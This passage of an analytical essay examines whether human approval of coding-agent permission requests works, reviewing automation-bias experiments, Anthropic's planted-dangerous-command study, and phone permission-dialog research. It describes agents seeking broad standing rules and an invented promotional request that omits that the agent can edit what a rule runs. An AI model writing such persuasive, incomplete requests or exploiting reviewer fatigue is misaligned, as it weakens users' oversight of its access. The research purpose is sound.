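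4. If there were no confirmation, the blame would fall on the builders and deployers, and other people would stay on their guard.

If these premises are true, an organisation is better off with no confirmation than with one that is only a formality. The first premise is true by definition, but the others need evidence.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the best-known work on blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Yet within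 two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

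The people in Elish's cases were operating or monitoring machines, not answering requests. The closest case to a confirmation is a 2015 proposal by Tesla that drivers "sign off" on each automated lane change by using the turn signal. Elish's evidence concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the American press, and not legal liability. One counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the lawsuits blamed the manufacturer instead of the technicians. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and that investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. A user who approves a command is in a weaker position to avoid blame than those technicians, because the command was on the screen.

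In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies ask of them. Green argues that the policies therefore give governments a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms.

One of Green's cases is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The sentencing judge had said that the sentence would have been the same regardless of the score, but nobody could check this. Human review has since become more popular as a safeguard. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default answer in American policy on government AI.

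Green's survey makes the third premise plausible, but it doesn't show how much more careful governments would have been without the policies. Users can be misled too. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention lift and pedestrian-crossing buttons that do nothing except give people a feeling of control. An approval prompt that a user always accepts may do little more than that.

A confirmation given without review still leaves a record. After an accident, an investigator can use it to find out which rule allowed a command, when it took effect and who approved it. But a program could log the rule and the time without asking anyone, so the human approval adds only a name. That name does harm if investigators take it as proof that somebody checked the request. The log would be fairer to the reviewer if it also recorded how long the request was on the screen and how many others arrived in the same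 hour.

Requiring confirmation may also deter bad requests. Aghion and Tirole caution against measuring a boss's influence by how often the boss overrules people, because subordinates don't propose what they expect the boss to reject. A reviewer who never refuses a request might therefore still be preventing bad ones. But the deterrent lasts only as long as requesters expect to be refused, and employees soon learn if their manager signs everything. It is unclear whether the prospect of refusal affects an AI agent's requests at all. For example, Codex's instructions are enough to explain why it doesn't propose a rule for `rm`.

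A better reply is that the reviewer can start checking when the stakes rise. The model predicts this, since the value of checking grows with B. Aghion and Tirole also describe superiors who knowingly approve a proposal that is not the best one, because they want a reputation for intervening only in important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping, since such a superior would still stop a harmful project. A user could sensibly approve rules for running tests without checking them and carefully read any rule that involves customers' data.

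For a confirmation to be more than a formality, the reviewer has to notice that the stakes have risen. That is difficult if the agent wrote the description, or if an ordinary-looking rule such as `npm test` allows far more than it appears to. The reviewer must also still be able to judge the request. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) discusses a prediction that once medical AI performs well enough, following its advice will become the standard of care. Doctors who departed from it would risk liability if the patient came to harm, so they would defer more, and their skills would fade. After ten years of deferring, a doctor may no longer be able to tell when the advice is wrong.

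The fourth premise is the weakest, because it depends on what the organisation would do without a confirmation step. An empty confirmation leaves the organisation less protected if it would otherwise give its agents less access, but removing the step gains little if the agents would then run unchecked. The Codex users who switched to Full Access would have been safer even with a prompt they never read, because the sandbox would still have blocked any command that needed to run outside it until they answered.

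## How well people check what a machine proposes

Since the 1990s, psychologists have planted errors in simulated cockpits and control rooms to measure how often people catch them. In 2026, Anthropic did the same with permission prompts for a coding agent. People caught almost every wrong proposal in some of these experiments and about one in seven in others.

### Advice that contradicts the instruments

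The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began writing about automation bias in the 1990s. Skitka's report to NASA on their research, *Automation*, describes two mistakes that this bias causes. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation failed to point it out. They make a commission error when they follow the automation's advice without checking it or despite contradictory information, as when they approve an unsound request.

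In an experiment by Skitka's team, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The team told these students that the aid made mistakes but the gauges and the map never did.

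The aid was wrong about 12 of the 100 events. Six times it gave no alert when the students needed to respond. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Another six times it recommended a response that the gauges or the map showed to be wrong, and students followed 3.92 of these recommendations on average. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

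On average, these students guessed that 82% of the aid's recommendations were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Although they expected some bad advice and had a perfectly reliable way to check for it, they followed about two thirds of it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Students with the aid still gave about 5 more correct responses overall than students without it. They gave about 11 more on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and about 6 fewer on the 12 that it got wrong. But the simulation counted every event equally, and some real permissions matter more than others.

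Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could check the aid's advice, another that they had to, and a third was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation.

On average, the students followed 3.25 of 6 wrong recommendations. Working with a partner, the on-screen reminder and the instruction to check made no difference. Only teaching students about the errors helped, and those who were taught this followed 2.59 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 among those who had learned only that they could check. None of the remedies reduced omission errors.

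The result for pairs casts some doubt on rules that rely on a second person, such as the EU's rule for biometric matches. The comparison isn't exact, because the EU requires each person to check separately. In Skitka's pairs, one student pressed all the buttons while the other worked through multiplication problems and helped keep watch.

Students taking part for course credit have little reason to care about a missed gauge, but professionals make similar errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots whose aircraft iced up in flight. An aid told the pilots which part of the aircraft had iced over, and one version also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with an aid than without one when it was right, and worse when it was wrong, even though they could feel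 from the aircraft's motion that the advice didn't fit. Wrong advice hurt their performance more when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the icing.

### Pilots who had to consent

Cockpit researchers call it "management by consent" when automation proposes an action and waits for a human to agree. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well this works with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. The automation proposed goals and actions, which the pilot could disallow. Every descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed.

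Some of the conflicts were in the goal itself. A related paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), gives the example of a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In other cases the clearance was reasonable, but the automation did less than the pilot expected, did more, or carried it out in an undesirable way.

Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially when short of time, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting conflicts in implementation. Olson and Sarter found that pilots were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected.

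*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how the 757's flight computer can make a change that the pilot doesn't notice. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, the computer also deletes the altitude restrictions the pilot had programmed for the descent. The designers assumed that a change of runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions useless. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to obey them. The pilot sees the new runway on the display, as expected, and often doesn't check anything else.

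Pilots of highly automated aircraft now look at the instruments that should confirm what they expect, instead of scanning all of them in turn. This is an efficient way to notice when an expected change hasn't happened, but pilots can easily miss a change they didn't expect.

An overly broad permission rule is one such extra. After a user approves a rule for `python`, the script they had in mind runs without a prompt, but its success doesn't show them what else the rule allows.

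Olson cites a simulator study, apparently the same one, in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automation went wrong. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to replace it.

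Distrusting the automation didn't protect these pilots either. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), the dissertation behind this research, lists high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation among the causes of poor detection. A pilot who trusts the controller has little reason to question a clearance. The effect of distrusting the automation is more surprising, but a suspicious reviewer still has to know what to look for, and Skitka's students also followed their aid even though they underrated it.

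Refusing a machine's proposal can also be hard work. In a survey of pilots by Olson and Sarter, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, and the rest involved taking manual control. A user of a coding agent can refuse with one keypress, but then has to work out what the agent should do instead.

Asking for consent can still help, since the novices in Clamann's study worked better when the computer requested approval for a change than when it imposed one. They also did better with automation that gathered information than with automation that helped them decide.

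### Looking without seeing

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that attention plays the central role in both complacency and bias. People become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with it for attention. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are consistent with this, since the students who learned about the errors still followed more than two of the six wrong recommendations.

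In Aghion and Tirole's model, a busy principal chooses how much to investigate. But if attention is the problem, a reviewer may choose to investigate, go through all the steps and still learn nothing.

To study how well people check a machine's proposals, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to diagnose it and order the right repair. Most had an automated aid that proposed a diagnosis. The most automated version also carried out the whole repair if the student confirmed its plan, much as a coding agent runs a command after its user says yes.

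The students knew the aid was not perfect, and the experimenters had told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. A check usually meant opening two to four readings. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about the next.

Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis. The rate was 36% for the most automated version and 43% and 50% for the other two, but these differences mean little with only 14 students in each group. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the task was well within the students' ability and the aid's proposal made them worse at it.

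Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but still missed the mistake. Students who caught it slowed down when the readings didn't fit, while those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

A log showing that a reviewer opened the relevant files would be weak evidence that they checked anything. Slowing down for some requests may be better evidence, since a reviewer who never slows down may not be absorbing what they read.

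Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what such people had noticed. In it, 88 students used the most automated version. The simulation stopped as soon as each student had responded to a wrong diagnosis at the end. The students then answered a questionnaire about what they had looked at and what it had shown.

Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened everything they needed to check it. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the real flow was much lower. Only one student had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

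Half of the 88 students had also seen the aid fail once at the start of the session. Only 4.5% of them accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of those who had never seen it fail. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in between had no clear effect, although the groups were too small to rule one out.

The students also saved effort on the hardest checks. In the first experiment, those with the most automated aid checked simple faults almost completely. For the most complex faults, a proper check meant intervening in the system and watching what happened, and they often skipped that part. Many requests from coding agents are similarly hard to check. Reading a proposed rule takes a second, but finding out what it allows may mean opening the project's configuration file or trying a command.

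All of this happened over a few hours in a laboratory, and Manzey and colleagues caution that the effects of experience normally develop over months or years.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest of these experiments appears in a product announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the command shown in one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

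The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed.

The testers would have added little as a second check after the classifier. They caught about 5% of the 116 commands it missed. If either could have refused a command, together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

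Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline. Another possibility is that the testers who got through 50 prompts were quicker and less careful from the start, since Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in everyday use. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, they were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous prompt, so their confirmations were not a complete formality. After 50 prompts, their catch rate was about 5%, and their confirmations were nearly a formality.

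The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to developers at work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment could do real damage. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real users also face subtler ones.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to support making auto mode the default. The announcement gives catch rates for the testers and the classifier but not how often each refused harmless commands in the study, and a classifier could reach an 89% catch rate by blocking nearly everything.

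That is unlikely to be the explanation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier would arguably be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The behavior of the 2026 testers suggests that few people review that carefully, at least when the project isn't theirs.

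### Why people refuse plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate at which they refuse permission prompts. It interprets the difference as a sign that people approve permission prompts by reflex but check other requests more carefully.

The two rates can't establish that, though it may be right. Plans may be faulty more often than commands. A plan can solve the wrong problem, touch the wrong files or include work that nobody wanted, while most prompts are for routine commands that almost any reviewer would allow. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to tell the agent what to change, whereas refusing a command may just leave the agent stuck.

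The number of requests could matter too. Anthropic describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. A plan usually covers many commands, so users have far fewer plans to review than individual commands, and they review them at a natural pause.

Olson and Sarter's findings on pilots suggest a further explanation. Pilots were especially poor at noticing when the automation implemented a clearance badly, and somewhat better at noticing when the goal was the problem. A plan is mostly about goals, and users know what they want the software to do, so they can tell if the plan is for something else. A shell command is implementation, which the agent may understand better than the user does. If this is the main explanation, showing users fewer prompts would not help much unless the remaining ones described effects that users could judge.

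These explanations could all be partly true. An experimenter could help separate them by planting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, and varying how many requests each person saw. A 39% refusal rate shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but without such an experiment we can't tell how many dangerous plans they would catch.

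Changes in the refusal rate over time are just as hard to interpret. The approval rate for permission prompts was 93% in Anthropic's earlier post and 97% by August 2026, so the refusal rate fell by more than half. The agent may have started making better requests, users may have stopped reading them, or both.

### When people check well

The experiments give very different catch rates for wrong proposals:

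| Experiment | Reviewers | Wrong proposal | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 14% |
| Skitka, first experiment | Students with an aid | Six recommendations that the instruments contradicted | 35% |
| Skitka, second experiment | 144 students, alone or in pairs | Six recommendations that the instruments contradicted | 46% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 students with an aid | One wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones | 57% |
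| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 44 students who had not seen the aid fail | One wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones | 80% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 44 students who had seen it fail once | One wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones | 95% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but working conditions plausibly explain part of the gap between the two ends of the table. The life-support students had hours of training and knew which readings would confirm or contradict each diagnosis. They had only a few proposals to check, and checking them was their main job. For Anthropic's testers, the prompts interrupted other work. People can evidently catch nearly all wrong proposals, but few users of coding agents work under conditions like the students'.

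People can also trust automation too little. *Humans and Automation*, by Parasuraman and Riley, distinguishes misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is not using it when it would help. Air traffic controllers, for example, may reject good advice because the system solves the problem differently than they would. A reviewer with this habit would refuse many sound requests, so a high refusal rate would be a sign of poor judgment rather than careful checking.

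Trust is also much easier to lose than to regain. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, one early failure sharply lowered students' trust in the aid. It took around 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the failure, and even then their trust stayed below that of students who had seen no early failure. But they checked the aid more thoroughly, opening 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the other students. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered.

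Users may therefore check a very reliable agent less well than a mediocre one, because they rarely see it fail. Athey and colleagues found the same problem in their model, but there people choose to investigate less because the AI is good. Many of the students in Manzey's study kept investigating but stopped taking in what they saw.

### From single actions to standing authority

None of these experiments deliberately included an unsound request for standing authority. Clamann's came closest, because the computer asked to take over part of a task for a while, but its suggestions were not deliberately bad. We therefore have to rely on the results for single actions, and there are reasons to expect people to judge requests for standing authority both better and worse than those results suggest.

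People may check a request for a standing rule more carefully than a request to run a command, because it should be rarer. It is also seldom urgent, so users need not face the time pressure that hurt the performance of Olson and Sarter's pilots. A user who receives one such request a week, separately from other work, might treat it more like a plan than a routine prompt.

Coding agents usually don't present it that way. Claude Code's "don't ask again" option appears in the middle of the kind of stream of prompts in which Anthropic's testers did so badly. Accepting it also immediately reduces interruptions. Users are most tempted to accept at the tenth prompt for the same command, and by then they may have stopped reading.

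Users' settings suggest that they grant standing authority freely. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing shell commands by June 2026. It found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which have much the same effect. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either answered "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips permission prompts.

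Some of those users may have known exactly what they were allowing and decided that the convenience was worth the risk. They also wrote the rules themselves, without a proposal from the agent, so badly worded requests can't be the only cause of broad permissions. But such users are unlikely to object much if an agent does propose a broad rule.

A user who mistakenly approves a standing rule also loses later chances to catch the mistake. Suppose an agent needs approval for a harmful command on ten occasions, and the user has a 13.6% chance of catching it each time. If the chances are independent, the user has about a 77% chance of refusing at least once. With a standing rule, the user has only a single 13.6% chance. The real advantage of repeated prompts is smaller, since someone who approves a command once will probably approve it again, and the first approval may already allow the damage.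 Still, a reviewer would have to check a standing rule far more carefully than a single action to be equally safe.

A user who approves a bad rule also gets little feedback. Olson points out that pilots become less likely to detect an error as the delay between an instruction and its effect grows, because they forget what they were expecting. Manzey's students learned to check after they saw the aid fail. A rule that is too broad may have no visible effect for months, and no prompt appears when the agent uses the extra permission.

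## How the form of a request changes the answer

People may accept a request in one form and refuse it in another, even though both grant the same authority. Most of the evidence comes from permission requests on phones. When an app requests access to the camera or the user's location, the phone shows a dialog and the user allows or denies it. Allowing access usually grants standing authority, and the app's developer may add a sentence explaining the request. A coding agent's expansion request has much the same parts, though what a rule for `npm test` allows is harder to picture than camera access.

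The phone experiments mostly measure how often people say yes. They rarely establish whether yes was the right answer, so a higher rate could mean that users understood the request better or that they were easier to persuade.

### Whether the request gives a reason

Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, had 473 people try mock-ups of 30 Android apps. Each app had four versions, which asked for a permission either at launch or when the app needed it, with or without a reason. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of a yes by 2.73. Odds are the number of yeses for each no, so the share of requests granted rises by a smaller factor. People granted about 74% of requests made at launch without a reason, and multiplying those odds by 2.73 gives about 89%, which cuts refusals by more than half.

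Many participants hadn't absorbed the reason. When the experimenters asked what the reason was, 49% of the answers were correct and 45% were unrelated. The effect also held among people who remembered at least one reason, so it wasn't limited to people who hadn't paid attention.

A bad reason for a request may work as well as a good one. *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) describes a 2014 experiment in which Tan and colleagues showed 772 smartphone users requests for six kinds of data. Users were more likely to grant a request that included a reason, whatever the reason said.

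But Berke and Johnson, who work at Google, found that giving a reason for a permission request had no effect on the answers of 2,579 American Android users. Participants imagined installing a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app, each of which asked for their location. Of those who saw no reason, 59% shared their location with the wallpaper app, compared with 56% of those promised better service, 56% of those told only that the app needed it to function, and 58% of those given a reason that mentioned advertising. Their answers depended on the app instead, with 43% of participants refusing the wallpaper app, 17% the news app and 2% the ride-sharing app. Only 32% could pick out the last reason they had seen, and the reasons had no detectable effect on them either.

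People are more likely to approve an app's permission request on their own phones when the app explains it. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded about 36,000 permission decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. Users denied 15.4% of requests without an explanation and 7.1% of those with one. The explanations were not assigned at random, so the apps that offered them may have been better in other ways. Some apps also show their own explanation first and send the official request only if the user agrees, so the count misses some refusals.

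These results could be consistent if a reason matters most when users can't guess why an app is asking. Users know why a ride-sharing app needs their location, but some of the 2021 mock-ups asked for a permission for a feature that users couldn't see. Tan's result fits less well because even empty reasons worked in that study. However, reasons were new on iPhones in 2014, and users may since have learned to skip them. Few users can guess why a coding agent has to run a particular command outside its sandbox, so a reason probably matters more there than in a ride-sharing app.

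### What the reason says

*The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025) varied the wording of a request piece by piece. It tested 320 versions, showing four to each of 960 people. The plainest version said something like "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly", and the odds of a yes to it were 1.76, a probability of about 64%. The table shows how changing one piece of the wording affects that probability.

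| Change to the plainest request | Odds of a yes multiplied by | Resulting share of yeses |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to collect or transfer personal data | 1.43 | 72% |
| Reminder that the user can change permissions anytime | 1.28 | 69% |
| Specific purpose instead of a vague one | 1.12 (not significant) | 66% |
| Mention of a privacy policy | 1.07 (not significant) | 65% |
| What the permission makes possible, instead of what won't work without it | 1.03 (not significant) | 64% |
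| "We would like" instead of "permission is needed" | 0.71 | 56% |

The promise worked best, although it came without any evidence. It also made people feel better informed, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.16 for stating a specific purpose. Mentioning a privacy policy had a similar but smaller effect, even though the request didn't link to one.

Users can change their minds, as the reminder says, but Elbitar and colleagues cite studies in which they rarely do. Users probably rarely change the rules in a coding agent's settings file either. Elbitar and colleagues suspect that the polite wording, "we would like", made the permission sound optional. The permission was optional, so that wording may have been more accurate.

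Codex's instructions tell the model to phrase its justification as a question. Only 3% of the sentences that Elbitar and colleagues collected from real apps were phrased as questions. They left questions out of their experiment, so their results don't show whether this phrasing helps.

There is less evidence on how mentioning gains or risks affects the answer. Both "this lets you scan documents" and "without this you cannot scan documents" describe the benefit of saying yes, and neither mentions a danger. Campus Technology's *For Mobile Users, Positive Safety Messages More Effective Than Security Warnings* (2014) reports on Purdue University researchers who gave people summary ratings of apps they might install. Information about an app's safety affected their choices more than information about its risks. If that carries over to coding agents, telling users what a rule cannot do would influence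 them more than warning them about what it can do. None of these experiments tested whether the order of gains and risks matters.

### Which answer is the default

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results from 73,675 people, on choices such as whether to donate organs or save for retirement. More people took an option when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. The difference was 0.68 standard deviations overall. For yes-or-no choices it averaged 27 percentage points, several times the effect of any phrase in the table above.

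Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant increase, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a decrease. Defaults had a larger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Users could easily take a preselected "don't ask again" as advice from a program that knows more about the command than they do.

Researchers also disagree about whether nudges, the broader group of techniques that includes defaults, work at all. One large analysis put their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations, but critics who corrected for unpublished failures estimated an effect close to zero. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, replied that averaging such different interventions is meaningless. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) likewise objects to treating the corrected average as the main finding. This dispute does little to weaken the results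 on defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of missing studies on defaults and found that, if anything, the missing ones had larger effects, though they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

A more important qualification is that a default's influence may depend on how quickly people decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) notes that many studies found no benefit from defaults, and tests whether time pressure is part of the explanation. Across its four experiments and four pilots, a default had more influence when people decided quickly, and its advantage was trivial or absent when they took longer. Someone who clears a permission prompt in a second, in the middle of other work, is deciding under the conditions in which defaults had the most influence.

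### When the request arrives

In the 2021 mock-ups, asking for a permission when the app needed it, rather than at launch, multiplied the odds of approval by 1.48. That would raise the 74% approval rate to about 81%. When the request also gave a reason, people granted it 92% of the time. Cao and colleagues found that users were more than twice as likely to deny a request they hadn't expected.

Coding agents nearly always ask for permission at the moment of need, because a blocked command triggers the request. This timing works well for a one-off approval, since the user can see what the command is for. It works less well for standing authority, because the user sees one good use of the rule and approves all the others too. Asking after the task is finished would remove the immediate reward for saying yes, though none of these experiments tested that. The effect of a long run of earlier prompts,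 which Anthropic's testers showed, would add to the effect of timing.

### Several permissions at once

Until 2015, Android apps asked for all their permissions at installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or not install the app. Berke and Johnson recall that people paid little attention to these lists and understood them poorly. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports field experiments on cookie notices with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. More visitors accepted tracking when the notice offered a single yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. In a field experiment with 40 people, putting more detailed choices on a notice's first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 percentage points, and removing the button to refuse raised it by 22 or 23.

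A request can bundle several permissions without being meant to trick the user. Some of the 19 app developers interviewed for *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) had asked for several permissions because they were unsure what each one covered, or because code from another company required them. A coding agent may likewise propose a broad rule because it can't predict which commands it will need. Claude Code can save several rules from one keypress without anyone having intended the user to overlook any of them.

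Offering a narrower option next to the broad one seems to help people match the access they grant to what an app needs. Berke and Johnson's dialog let people share either a precise location or an approximate one, and selected neither in advance. Among those who gave access, 91% chose precise for the ride-sharing app, and 71% chose approximate for the news app, which needs only the general area. The same people had mostly ignored the reasons given, but they could tell how much the app needed once they saw the choice. Even so, 19% of all participants gave the wallpaper app their precise location.

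The equivalent for a coding agent would be to offer a choice between `npm test` alone and `npm test` followed by anything. But while users know roughly what a taxi needs, many don't know what an asterisk in a rule allows.

### One request in two forms

Here is an invented expansion request in a neutral form:

> Permission is needed to run this project's tests without asking. The rule covers any command that begins with `npm test`. The project's configuration file decides what that command runs, and the agent can already edit that file. The rule stays until you delete it.
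>
> Allow once / Allow from now on / Don't allow

And in a promotional one:

> We need `npm test` for the agent to work correctly. We never touch anything outside your project. You can change this in settings anytime.
>
> **Keep going without interruptions** (already selected) / Not now

Both would save the same rule. They differ in seven ways:

| Feature | Neutral | Promotional | Measured effect |
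|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | "Permission is needed" | "We need" | None detected on phones |
| Purpose | Running the tests | Working correctly | None detected on phones |
| Promise | None | "We never touch anything outside your project" | Odds of a yes up by 43% for a similar promise |
| Duration | Stays until deleted | "You can change this in settings anytime" | Odds up by 28%, compared with saying nothing |
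| Selected answer | None | Yes | 27 points on average, compared with a preselected no |
| One-time option | Offered | Missing | Not measured in these experiments |
| What the agent can already edit | Stated | Left out | Not measured in these experiments |

Adding these effects together would be a mistake. None of the phone requests contained both the promise and the reminder, and Jachimowicz and colleagues left out studies that compared a preselected answer with no selection. No one has tested the neutral description of the rule's duration against the promotional one, though both describe the same fact.

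The promotional writer also avoids "we would like", the one phrase that lowered approvals. Only the promise is a clear problem for accuracy. The agent can change what `npm test` runs, so the rule lets it reach outside the project, whatever it intends to do. The neutral version includes this information, but the promotional version omits it. That omission may be the most important difference between the two, although it is one of the differences without a measured effect.

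### Reasons a reviewer can check

Requests should include reasons, because a reviewer who sees only `npm test *` has to guess what it is for, and a guess is hardly a better basis for a decision than a stated reason.

Giving a reason for a request can raise acceptance without improving judgment. If a reason raised approvals from 74% to 89% for sound and unsound requests alike, the share of unsound requests caught would fall from 26% to 11%. Something similar happened in a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. When the AI explained its recommendations, people became more likely to accept them whether or not they were right, and the explanations did not make the people and the AI more accurate together. The participants weren't granting permissions,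 but like a reviewer, they had to tell good recommendations from bad.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* comes closer to examining standing authority. Wu, Yang and colleagues asked about 200 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with other software. For each item, participants could answer yes or no, for that occasion or permanently. They chose "always share" about a third of the time, with rates ranging from 22% for finance to 56% for entertainment.

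Some of the items were unnecessary for the task, and every question came with a warning that this could happen. When participants recognized that an item was unnecessary, they shared it 38% of the time. When they wrongly thought it necessary, they shared it 78% of the time, and in 30% of cases they did so permanently. Wu and colleagues didn't vary the wording, so this doesn't prove that a persuasive reason would have changed anyone's mind. But it suggests that such a reason would work by convincing people that the task requires an item, since most people share what they believe is required.

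A useful reason is one that the reviewer, or a program working for the reviewer, could check before answering. The reviewer can check "The configuration file currently runs the tests in this folder" by opening the file, and "The last three attempts failed because the sandbox blocked the network" by reading the log, if there is one. "We will only use this for testing" can't be checked because it is a promise about the future, and "this is safe" only states the conclusion that the reviewer is supposed to reach. When a bad project could do real harm, Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal should hold out for checkable evidence and ignore both of these statements.

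In the 2025 phone experiment, giving a specific purpose for a request made people feel better informed and more satisfied with their decision without significantly raising approvals, which is roughly what a reviewer would want. Making an unproven promise raised both approvals and the feeling of being informed, which is a worrying combination.

A specific reason can still be false. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect. Even a true and relevant reason doesn't guarantee a good decision. Telling people that a wallpaper app would use their location for advertising didn't make them noticeably more likely to refuse. But if a reason can be checked, somebody else can catch a false one even if the user doesn't read it. Elbitar and colleagues propose, for example, that app stores verify developers' promises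 before publishing an app.

### Requests written by persuasive models

An app's developer writes one sentence justifying a request to all users, while a language model can write a new justification for each request and fit it to the user and the task. The persuasiveness of such models therefore matters.

Most of that research is about opinions. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it well made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

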